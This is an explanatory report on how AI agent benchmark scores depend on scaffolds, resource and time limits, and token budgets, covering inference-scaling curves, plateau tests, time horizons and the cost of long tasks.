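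Some combinations of model and scaffold stood out. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other scaffolds on the larger set, apparently because it stopped when a response hit the length cap, while Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks but less than 2 points ahead on the larger set. A tester who tried only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how well OpenCode works with the other.

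*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 642 coding tasks. The best and worst of three scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so there was little room for a difference. There was more room on Liu and Han's hard tasks, where most models solved about half or fewer.

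The average difference between mature scaffolds thus usually seems to be small when they give a model equivalent access to a computer. On a coding task, a model with a command line can do nearly everything that a fancier tool would allow. On GAIA, performance depends heavily on whether and how the agent can reach the web. Scores also depend on how well the scaffold is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

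Turning reasoning off may also have widened Starace's gaps. When Liu and Han turned it off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two scaffolds. This is weak evidence, because 11 points is only about five of the 45 tasks. A new GAIA comparison that reran every scaffold with the same tools and reasoning on would show how much of the 28 points comes from the scaffold.

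The strongest evidence for large effects comes from Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In some cases one scaffold matched another's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, and on most benchmarks the ranking of models changed substantially with the scaffold. But they mainly compared scaffolds made for a particular benchmark with one general-purpose scaffold, which is a bigger change than swapping one coding product for another. Most of the specialised scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so the scaffold's effect is hard to separate from that of the tasks.

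The newer studies also find that costs differ more than success rates, though not by a factor of 40. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest for one model, but less than 10% more for Claude Opus 5.5. A lightweight scaffold isn't always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens.

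### Memory, clocks and turn caps

Agents in coding tests work inside a container, an isolated environment with a fixed share of a computer's memory and processing power. If an agent exceeds its memory limit even briefly, the system may shut down the container, and the task counts as a failure. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* varied only these resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. The table shows three of the six resource settings.

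| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the benchmark's specification | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the memory limit prevented most of the crashes but barely affected the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further increased the score by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let agents succeed with methods that would not have worked before. In one statistics task, some models install a large set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others do the mathematics with Python's standard library and need far less. A tight limit therefore favours models that tend to use less memory.

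The effect is smaller on less demanding tasks. On SWE-bench, increasing memory fivefold raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

Time limits add the speed of the model's provider to what the test measures. If the limit is L seconds, the model takes m seconds to reply and each command takes c seconds, the agent can complete about

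n = L/(m + c)

steps. With a limit of 900 seconds, replies that take 20 seconds and commands that take 10, it gets 30 steps. If the provider is busy and replies take 50 seconds, it gets 15. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but has not measured the effect. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that slow replies and retries ate into the time available on Terminal-Bench 2, and that running several tasks at once slowed their downloads. Removing the time and memory limits raised scores by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits but that the models solved reliably without them.

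On longer tasks, agents can fail mainly because they run out of time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) allows 90 minutes per task, and in 79% of the unresolved runs the agent was still working when time ran out. Its rankings therefore partly reflect how fast a model works.

Turn caps have a similar effect. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering work, agents hit the turn limit in 36% of failed runs when they used a command line and 55% when they used a graphical interface. A single typed command can replace many clicks, which may explain the difference. A "turn" can also contain different numbers of model calls in different scaffolds. Vats and Golev capped Goose and OpenHands at 40 turns but could not cap OpenCode, so OpenCode runs that would have hit the turn limit in the other two scaffolds timed out instead.

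A model that timed out might not have succeeded with more time. Agents that cannot solve a task often keep trying. In the scaffold comparison by Dan and colleagues, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. When Liu and Han gave Qwen3.8-27B a longer time limit in OpenCode on the hard tasks, all the timeouts disappeared, but the number of solved tasks changed by only one.

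The number of failed runs that hit the time limit caps how much extra time could raise a score. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit in 78 of its 642 runs on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but 65 of those passed anyway, because the grader grades whatever code is there at the deadline. If the other 13 had all passed with more time, the score would have risen by only 2 points. Weaker models can lose more to time limits. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), the weakest agents on Terminal-Bench ran out of time more often than they submitted a wrong answer.

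Testers also have to decide how to score runs that crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and another 10 crash. Its score is 60% if crashes count as failures, as in Vats and Golev's study, and 67% if the tester drops them, as Liu and Han do. *Benchmarks as Software* leaves infrastructure failures, about 27% of all runs, out of its analysis of why agents fail. For their scaffold comparison, Dan and colleagues repeated each crashed run once, which avoids the choice in most cases. But they also repeated failed runs that had hit the time limit, which gave slow agents a second chance.

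## How a token budget hides successes

A token budget, like a time limit, ends some runs before the agent has finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers six hacking tasks that would each take a human expert about eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt only when AISI removed the cap.

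Testers can estimate how many successes a token cap hides without repeating the test at every budget. They give the agent one large budget, record how many tokens each successful run had used when it succeeded, and count the successes that a smaller budget would have cut off.

### Building the curve

Take a task that an agent either solves or doesn't. Let sᵢ be 1 if run i ever succeeds and 0 if it never does, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is

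Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The scaling curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N.

Suppose an agent makes five runs. Four of them succeed, after 0.4, 1.2, 6 and 18 million tokens, and the fifth never does.

| Cap | Runs that have succeeded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 2 million | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 10 million | 3 of 5 | 60% |
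| 20 million | 4 of 5 | 80% |

All four scores come from the same model doing the same work. Budgets range from thousands of tokens to tens of millions, so testers usually plot such curves on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the budget by the same factor.

A curve built this way can never fall, because a run counts as solved from its first success onwards, even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

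The curve may be too low at small budgets. An agent with 20 million tokens has no reason to hurry, whereas one that knows it has only 1 million might skip some checks and submit sooner. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study in which coding agents control robots, notes that its curves show when the recorded runs succeeded, and that an agent told to work within a smaller budget might do better or worse.

A curve that is still rising when the token budget runs out doesn't guarantee that a larger budget would help, and it hardly did for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. In METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other models, some curves jump just before the budget runs out because the scaffold reminds the model to submit when it is nearly out of tokens. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) adds that an agent with too few tokens may "panic" and submit many of its solutions at the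 last moment.

### Is the curve still rising?

McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the right end of the curve. If y(cap) is the score at the full budget and y(cap/2) the score at half of it, the slope is

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2).

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it to a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a gain below 1 percentage point on this scale as a sign of a plateau.

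In the five-run example with a cap of 20 million tokens, the slope is (80 − 60)/0.301, or about 66 points, so the curve is clearly still rising. With a cap of 5 million, the slope would be zero, because no run succeeded between 2.5 and 5 million tokens. The tester would report a plateau, although half of the successes needed more than 5 million tokens.

Five runs are far too few for this test, but even larger samples can give unreliable results. A slope of 1 point per tenfold increase means the last doubling added only 0.3 points. On a benchmark of 86 tasks with five runs each, two late successes out of 430 runs add 0.47 points, which gives a slope of 1.5, enough to classify the curve as still rising.

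### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues used these formulas in the broadest comparison so far. In the main experiment, they tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. These were FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), SWE-Bench Pro (long software tasks), Humanity's Last Exam without its multiple-choice questions, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the hard part of HealthBench.

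They also reused AISI's earlier runs on two hacking benchmarks. One is a set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must break into a system to find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, is the simulated network attack that no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten models had attempted the first and five the second, including Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. The budget per run was 50 million tokens for the first and up to 100 million for the second, counting input, output and reasoning tokens.

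In the main experiment, all models ran at high reasoning effort in the same ReAct scaffold, which compacted the conversation when it passed 130,000 tokens. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was correct. Each model made ten runs per task, five with feedback on whether its submissions were correct and five without, for a total of almost 24,000 runs.

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their caps with scores at budgets typical of published evaluations, to see what ordinary tests miss. Where the published budgets varied, they used the top of the range as the baseline. The table gives the average gain and its spread across models. The last column divides the gain by log₁₀ of the ratio between the two budgets, which makes it easier to compare benchmarks with very different budget increases.

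| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
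| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench looks very different in the last two columns because its budget rose by only 37%. It gained just 1.3 points, but relative to the budget increase, its score was climbing almost as fast as the score on FrontierMath. By contrast, SWE-Bench Pro was close to flat, and HealthBench gained almost nothing from a budget 625 times as large.

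The starting point for Terminal-Bench was also generous. The benchmark's public leaderboard limits time rather than tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues checked how many tokens their own runs had used by the leaderboard's time limit. The figure of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to 3.3 hours, the longest limit for any task, while the median task gets 15 minutes.

The FrontierMath result is the least certain of the five. It is based on only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems. The spread between models is nearly as large as the gain, and the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the others. The problems also come from the public part of the benchmark, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

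With extra tokens, scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they were not. Even the 8.3-point gain is probably larger than what a user would get from the extra tokens, because part of it comes from counting a question as correct if any of several submitted answers was right.

By the slope test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. Results on the other three main benchmarks were mixed. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, no model levelled off before 64,000 tokens, but without feedback five of the six did before 5 million. FrontierMath is again the hardest to judge, because one late success among a model's 60 runs in one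 feedback condition produces a slope of 5.5 points.

### Why 25% and 1.3 points can both be right

In its summary of this work, AISI wrote that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues report much smaller figures for the same benchmarks, with gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points.

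The figures differ mostly because they measure gains from different starting budgets. Typical budgets run from about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and from about 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's comparison starts near the bottom of both ranges, and the smaller figures start at the top. A tester who allows 1 million tokens misses many successes, but 7 million is enough to capture most of them on Terminal-Bench.

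AISI's figure is also probably a relative increase rather than a gain in percentage points. The post also gives a figure of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions. The average FrontierMath score rose 11.7 points between 1 and 10 million tokens. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam can't have risen more than 11.9 points from 1 million tokens upwards, since that was its whole gain from 64,000. These two gains can't average 22 points. But the models averaged 62.5% on FrontierMath at 10 million tokens, up from about 51% at 1 million, which is a relative increase of 23%.

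If the software figure is also relative, it means a gain of roughly 13 percentage points, because the models ended at about 66% on the two software benchmarks. Readers who take "25%" as percentage points would then think the gain was nearly twice as large as it was.

### Equal gains for every doubling

The case for very large budgets is strongest in hacking tests. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published a joint result, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private task collection. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, including input, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something similar to keep long runs going.

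About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate increased by about the same number of points every time the budget doubled, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

y(t) ≈ a + b · log₂(t),

where b is the gain per doubling. To illustrate the stakes, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes 4.6 doublings, so b would be 5.4 points. If the line continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per run. It has to bend eventually, because a success rate cannot pass 100%.

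Individual runs were fairly cheap. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs averaged less than $1 on easy challenges and up to $20 on most of the harder ones, with a few approaching $100. The total cost grows because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several runs of each.

AISI says its samples were large enough to show that more tokens help but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, although older models gained less than newer ones in the same type of scaffold.

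On some hacking tests, the curve of success against token budget is indeed flat. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report of a joint testing exercise, used recorded runs to simulate a range of token limits. For a model it calls Model E, a much larger budget made almost no difference on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. On Intercode, where the models did better, nearly all successes took fewer than 2.5 million tokens, and only about 4% of runs hit the limit. In AISI's earlier work, many models also levelled off quickly, because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. A flat curve for one model is therefore weak evidence that the next model's curve will be flat on the same tasks.

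Software results are also less dramatic. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget at the time, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Five million tokens may have allowed less work in that test than in AISI's, because a limitation of OpenAI's interface made METR's scaffold use more tokens per action. AISI cites METR's results as a sign that the steady growth may not extend to all software tasks.

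### Where the straight line comes from

Success rises evenly as the token budget grows, even though any single run either succeeds or fails. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, trace this pattern to the individual tasks. When a model solves the same task several times, the number of tokens it needs varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale, so the curve for one task is a steep S. The model almost never succeeds below a certain budget, and once the budget is somewhat above that level, extra tokens add very little.

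The benchmark's curve is the average of many such S-shaped curves, each rising at a different budget. Suppose 5% of the tasks become solvable at around 1 million tokens, another 5% at 2 million, another 5% at 4 million and so on. Each doubling then adds 5 points to the score, so the benchmark's curve looks smooth even though every task has a fairly sharp threshold.

The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on which tasks the benchmark includes. If all the tasks needed about 1 million tokens, the curve would rise sharply around that point and then stay flat, even for a model that could work productively for 50 million tokens on a longer task. AISI's collection apparently contains tasks of many sizes, which is why its curves keep climbing.

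Analysing tasks individually might also reduce the compute needed for testing. Jorgensen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, which was enough to distinguish successive generations of AI models. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. A serious limitation of short runs is that the fits do not predict well which tasks a new model will be the first to solve.

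### Why some curves flatten early

Scores on HealthBench level off sooner than on any other benchmark in the comparison. The model reads a medical conversation and writes a reply without tools. It cannot examine a patient or run a test, so it has little left to do after the first few drafts. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code or trying out an attack, which fits the strong growth on hacking tasks and Terminal-Bench. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible explanations. The models may lack the medical knowledge, the small language model that graded the replies may not detect further improvement, or the scaffold may be a poor fit for the task.

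The records of how the runs ended show how much room was left for a larger budget. In the runs with feedback, a run stopped as soon as the agent submitted a fully correct answer. As with time limits, a higher cap could have helped only the unsolved runs that reached it:

| Benchmark | Runs that used up the budget | Runs stopped for repeating an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.2% | 21.0% |
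| FrontierMath | 5.0% | 30.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2% | 46.2% |
| HealthBench | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3% | 31.0% |

If every run that ran out of tokens on SWE-Bench Pro had succeeded with more, the score would have risen by 0.3 points, so raising the cap from 30 million to 300 million tokens would have been a waste of money under these rules. On Terminal-Bench, the same calculation gives a possible gain of up to 13 points.

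The second column accounts for most of the remaining failures. To avoid endless loops, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a language model judged that the agent's last three or more submissions amounted to the same answer. Many of those agents had probably run out of ideas, but the rule makes it impossible to know whether some would have found a new approach later. On Humanity's Last Exam, it stopped eleven times as many runs as the token budget did, so the plateau there is partly due to the stopping rule.

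Other limits can flatten a curve in the same way. SWE-Bench Pro's published evaluations stop agents after 50 to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that an agent has used about 473,000 tokens on average after 50 turns. If a tester kept the 50-turn cap and raised the token budget to 30 million, the curve would level off around half a million tokens, because few runs would use many more before reaching the cap. The tester might wrongly conclude that the model cannot use more tokens, when the turn cap had prevented it from doing so. A scaffold without compaction produces a similar false plateau once the context window is full.

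### When more work makes the answer worse

Some studies find that scores fall as the budget grows, which the curves described so far cannot show. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested five models on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. They started a fresh run for every budget, and whenever the agent tried to finish before reaching that budget, the scaffold told it to continue.

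Scores usually rose and then levelled off or dropped, though in some cases they fell from the start. Agents often got a task right at one budget and wrong at the next. Li and colleagues give two explanations. As the conversation grew, earlier material interfered with sound reasoning, and the agent lost correct answers. Each budget also involved a new run, which could go wrong by chance.

They define a plateau statistically to deal with the second problem. For each task, they subtract the success rate at one budget from the success rate at the next, and they average these differences to get d̄. They then calculate a lower confidence bound

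C = d̄ − z · σ · √((N − n)/(N − 1)),

where σ is the standard error of d̄ from a bootstrap, n is the number of tasks tested out of the N in the full benchmark, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. A step up in budget counts as a real gain only if C is above zero, and the plateau begins after the last step that passes.

For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, every step from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens passed the test. For the step from 112,000 to 128,000, the bound C was −0.045, so Li and colleagues put the plateau at 112,000. The bound shows only that 189 tasks, each run once, were not enough to confirm a gain. With a small sample, this test therefore tends to indicate a plateau too readily, whereas under the slope test a curve can be classified as rising because of two lucky runs.

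These budgets are much smaller than AISI's 50 million tokens, partly because Li and colleagues count only the length of the conversation, while AISI also counts the earlier tokens the model rereads at each step. A conversation that grows to 128,000 tokens in 40 equal steps would use about 2.6 million by AISI's count.

Li and colleagues also checked whether their way of prolonging the runs had caused the plateau. They tried having the agent summarise its progress before each turn and having GPT-5 check its work. GPT-5's checks raised the scores, most clearly on coding, but the curves still levelled off or fell. They conclude that the plateau is an inherent limit of working longer in a single run.

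That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment tested the alternatives on only two models, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and left out methods that shrink the context, such as the compaction that let agents in AISI's tests run for tens of millions of tokens. Forcing an agent to continue after it has finished also gives it a chance to spoil a good answer, which it would not have if it were free to stop. The experiment does show that extra tokens can do harm when the conversation fills up with old material and only the final answer counts.

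### Plateaus at the top and the bottom

A curve can also flatten because the model has solved nearly everything or because it is stuck. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found plateaus for the oldest and newest of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stalled early in the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the 32 steps. The slope test does not distinguish these cases, so interpreting a plateau requires knowing the score at which it occurs.

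AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its narrower hacking tasks. Without a limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate their time horizons. The limit also keeps results comparable with those of older models, though AISI acknowledges that these results understate what the models can do. For The Last Ones, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that scores would keep rising with more.

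## Why long tasks are cut off first

A job that would take a skilled person a day usually takes an agent far more tokens than a ten-minute fix, so a token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, while short ones still get a full attempt. This especially affects time horizons, because they depend on how well a model does as tasks get longer.

### Tokens and human working time

AISI measured the relation on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks. For each task, it compared the human working time with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. In both collections the points scatter widely around a power law:

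tokens = a · Lᵇ

Here L is the task's length in hours of skilled human work, a is the number of tokens a one-hour task takes, and the exponent b is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. An eight-hour task takes 4.3 times as many tokens as a one-hour task if b is 0.7, and eight times as many if b is 1.

The pattern holds even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so AISI thinks the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, and that the extra tokens on long tasks aren't just waste. Selection could distort the fit in either direction. Agents may solve only the long tasks that happen to need few tokens, which would make the line too flat. They also solve long tasks less often, and the lowest token count among a few successes will tend to be higher than the lowest among many, which would make the line too steep.

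AISI illustrates the relation with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures grow much faster than the fitted exponent implies. If an hour's work takes 1 million tokens, a 40-hour week should take 13 to 40 million. The exponent is still the safer guide, although ordinary runs can use far more tokens than the one that uses the fewest.

The relation may differ outside software and hacking. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested it on a public collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Tokens per correct answer again grew more slowly than human time, so b was below 1. But the chance of success fell exponentially as problems got longer, dropping to 50% on problems that take people only a few hours. The models were limited on harder problems by their reliability rather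 than by the number of tokens each success took, so a limited token budget does not always explain failure on a long task.

### Fitting a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon and timed people with relevant expertise on the same tasks as the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. Professionals in software, machine learning and security attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

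The model then makes about six to eight attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^β)

where p(L) is the predicted chance of success on a task of length L, H is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off. At L = H, the formula gives exactly one half. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = H · (1/4)^(1/β)

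With H = 8 hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is 2 hours. With β = 0.6, about the slope METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, it is 48 minutes.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

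An imaginary model can illustrate how a cap affects the fit. It uses about 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, with some variation between runs, and the tester stops every run at 2.5 million tokens.

| Task length | Typical tokens for a success | Success with no cap | Share of successes within the cap | Success with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250,000 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
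| 1 hour | 1 million | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 4 million | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 16 hours | 16 million | 40% | 0% | 0% |

If we draw straight lines between the rows on a logarithmic scale, the same model's 50% horizon is 8 hours with no cap and about 1.7 hours with it. The 80% horizon falls less, from 1 hour to 37 minutes, because it depends on shorter tasks.

### The same models with twenty times the tokens

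Using real runs of its hacking tasks, AISI counted any success that came after a token cap as a failure, fitted an 80% time horizon, and repeated the fit with a larger cap. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours at 50 million. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure may be unreliable because recent models solve too many of these tasks at large budgets for a good fit.

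If running out of tokens were the only cause of failure, then by the power law a budget 20 times as large would cover tasks 20^(1/b) times as long, which is 20 times for b = 1 and 72 times for b = 0.7. The horizons rose only six- or sevenfold, so the models must also fail long tasks for other reasons, such as making a mistake from which they never recover.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI had earlier estimated, using a cap of 2.5 million tokens, that the best models' horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That increase would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to 2.9 months, though the 4.7-month and 60% estimates cover different periods.

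The trend gets steeper because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. Suppose an older model stalls early and has a horizon of 30 minutes at either budget, while a newer one reaches 2 hours at the small budget and 14 hours at the large one. The horizon doubles twice from the older model to the newer at the small budget, and almost five times at the large one.

This may not carry over to other tasks. On METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code hardly changed between 8 million and 32 million tokens.

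### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that its predecessors could not, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency, and define them task by task:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which rules out a single lucky success.
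- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed, counting only the tasks within the model's reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

They then used regressions to estimate how each measure changed from one model generation to the next, controlling for task difficulty. The table shows which improvements were statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Efficiency |
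|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Better | Better | Better |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Better | Better | Better |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Better | Better | Better |
| FrontierMath | Better | Better | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Better | Better | No clear change |
| HealthBench | Better | No clear change | Better |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from gains in reach and reliability. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, both gains were concentrated on the harder tasks.

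Newer models can solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, so their efficiency might look worse than it is. When McFadyen and colleagues compared models only on tasks that every model could solve, the overall pattern stayed the same.

Reach and reliability are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs. At a success rate of 50%, the chance is 81%. If a newer model has only become more consistent on such a task, the analysis will often count the task as newly within reach.

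A tight token cap hides only some of this progress. Efficiency gains are still measurable on a small budget, because the model gets more work done with the same number of tokens. But if a model has become able to complete a task that takes 20 million tokens, a test with a limit of 2.5 million won't detect it.

Although newer models do better on average, AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the collection. AISI gave this figure ahead of its full analysis, and chance could account for some of it. If two identical models each solve a task half the time and get five runs each, the second will score below the first 38% of the time. Still, a company that relies on a model for one particular job shouldn't assume that the next version will do it better.

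### Are longer tasks getting too expensive?

A longer time horizon is less useful in practice if reaching it costs more than paying a person to do the work. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the trend in time horizons might obscure a steep rise in spending. He feared the best results were becoming "the Formula 1 of AI performance", possible but not practical.

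Ord used a METR chart of each model's time horizon against the money allowed per task. Dividing the money by the horizon gives a cost per human working hour. Every model has a sweet spot where this cost is lowest. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon, and Ord marks a saturation point where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

At their sweet spots, the models cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task, so a horizon less than three times as long took about 25 times the budget. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

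Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use to lag further behind METR's trend over time. He noted that the chart covered few models, that some curves jumped at the end because the model didn't submit its answer until the last moment, and that the prices for OpenAI's newer models seemed to be estimates based on o1, an expensive older model.

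Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, replied that the bill can rise because the model does bigger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or because it spends more relative to the human cost of the same job. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $3 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $24. The bill is eight times higher, but if a person costs $120 an hour, both models cost 2.5% of human labour. If the successor instead needed $480, half the human cost, the longer horizon would have come partly from heavier spending, and spending can't keep rising relative to human cost for long before people are cheaper.

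Greenblatt expects a model's cost to rise roughly in proportion to task length at first, then much faster as the task approaches the limit of the model's ability. With a better model, the proportional rise continues to longer tasks. He illustrated this with invented data, and only suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from extending this range. AISI's exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 supports his view of the initial rise, since it means tokens per human hour stay level or fall as tasks get longer, at least in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens.

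In later discussion, Ord pointed out that newer models aren't cheaper at every task length. On METR's curves, o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 when the budget is small. Ord accepted Greenblatt's reply that METR had made the curves by cutting off runs that had a large budget, so the curves may understate what a model could do with a small one.

In METR's published run data, when recent frontier models succeed at tasks close to their own 50% horizon, the median token cost is about 3% of the cost of the human work. This share hasn't risen from one model generation to the next. Capping spending at 1/32 of the human cost doesn't slow progress much either, since the horizon still doubles about every three months.

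These results differ so much from Ord's partly because he divided a budget by a horizon. A model's 50% horizon rises when it starts to solve tasks much longer than that horizon, and the budget has to cover those tasks too. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon might need a $20 limit because some of its successes are on eight-hour tasks. Ord's method would give $10 an hour, although the eight-hour tasks cost only $2.50 an hour. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29 each.

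The 3% figure leaves out some costs. At the 50% horizon half the attempts fail, so if failures cost as much as successes, each success costs about 6%, plus the time someone spends checking which attempts worked. Models also probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks at any given length. Including failed runs raises the ratio for some reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, but there is still no upward trend.

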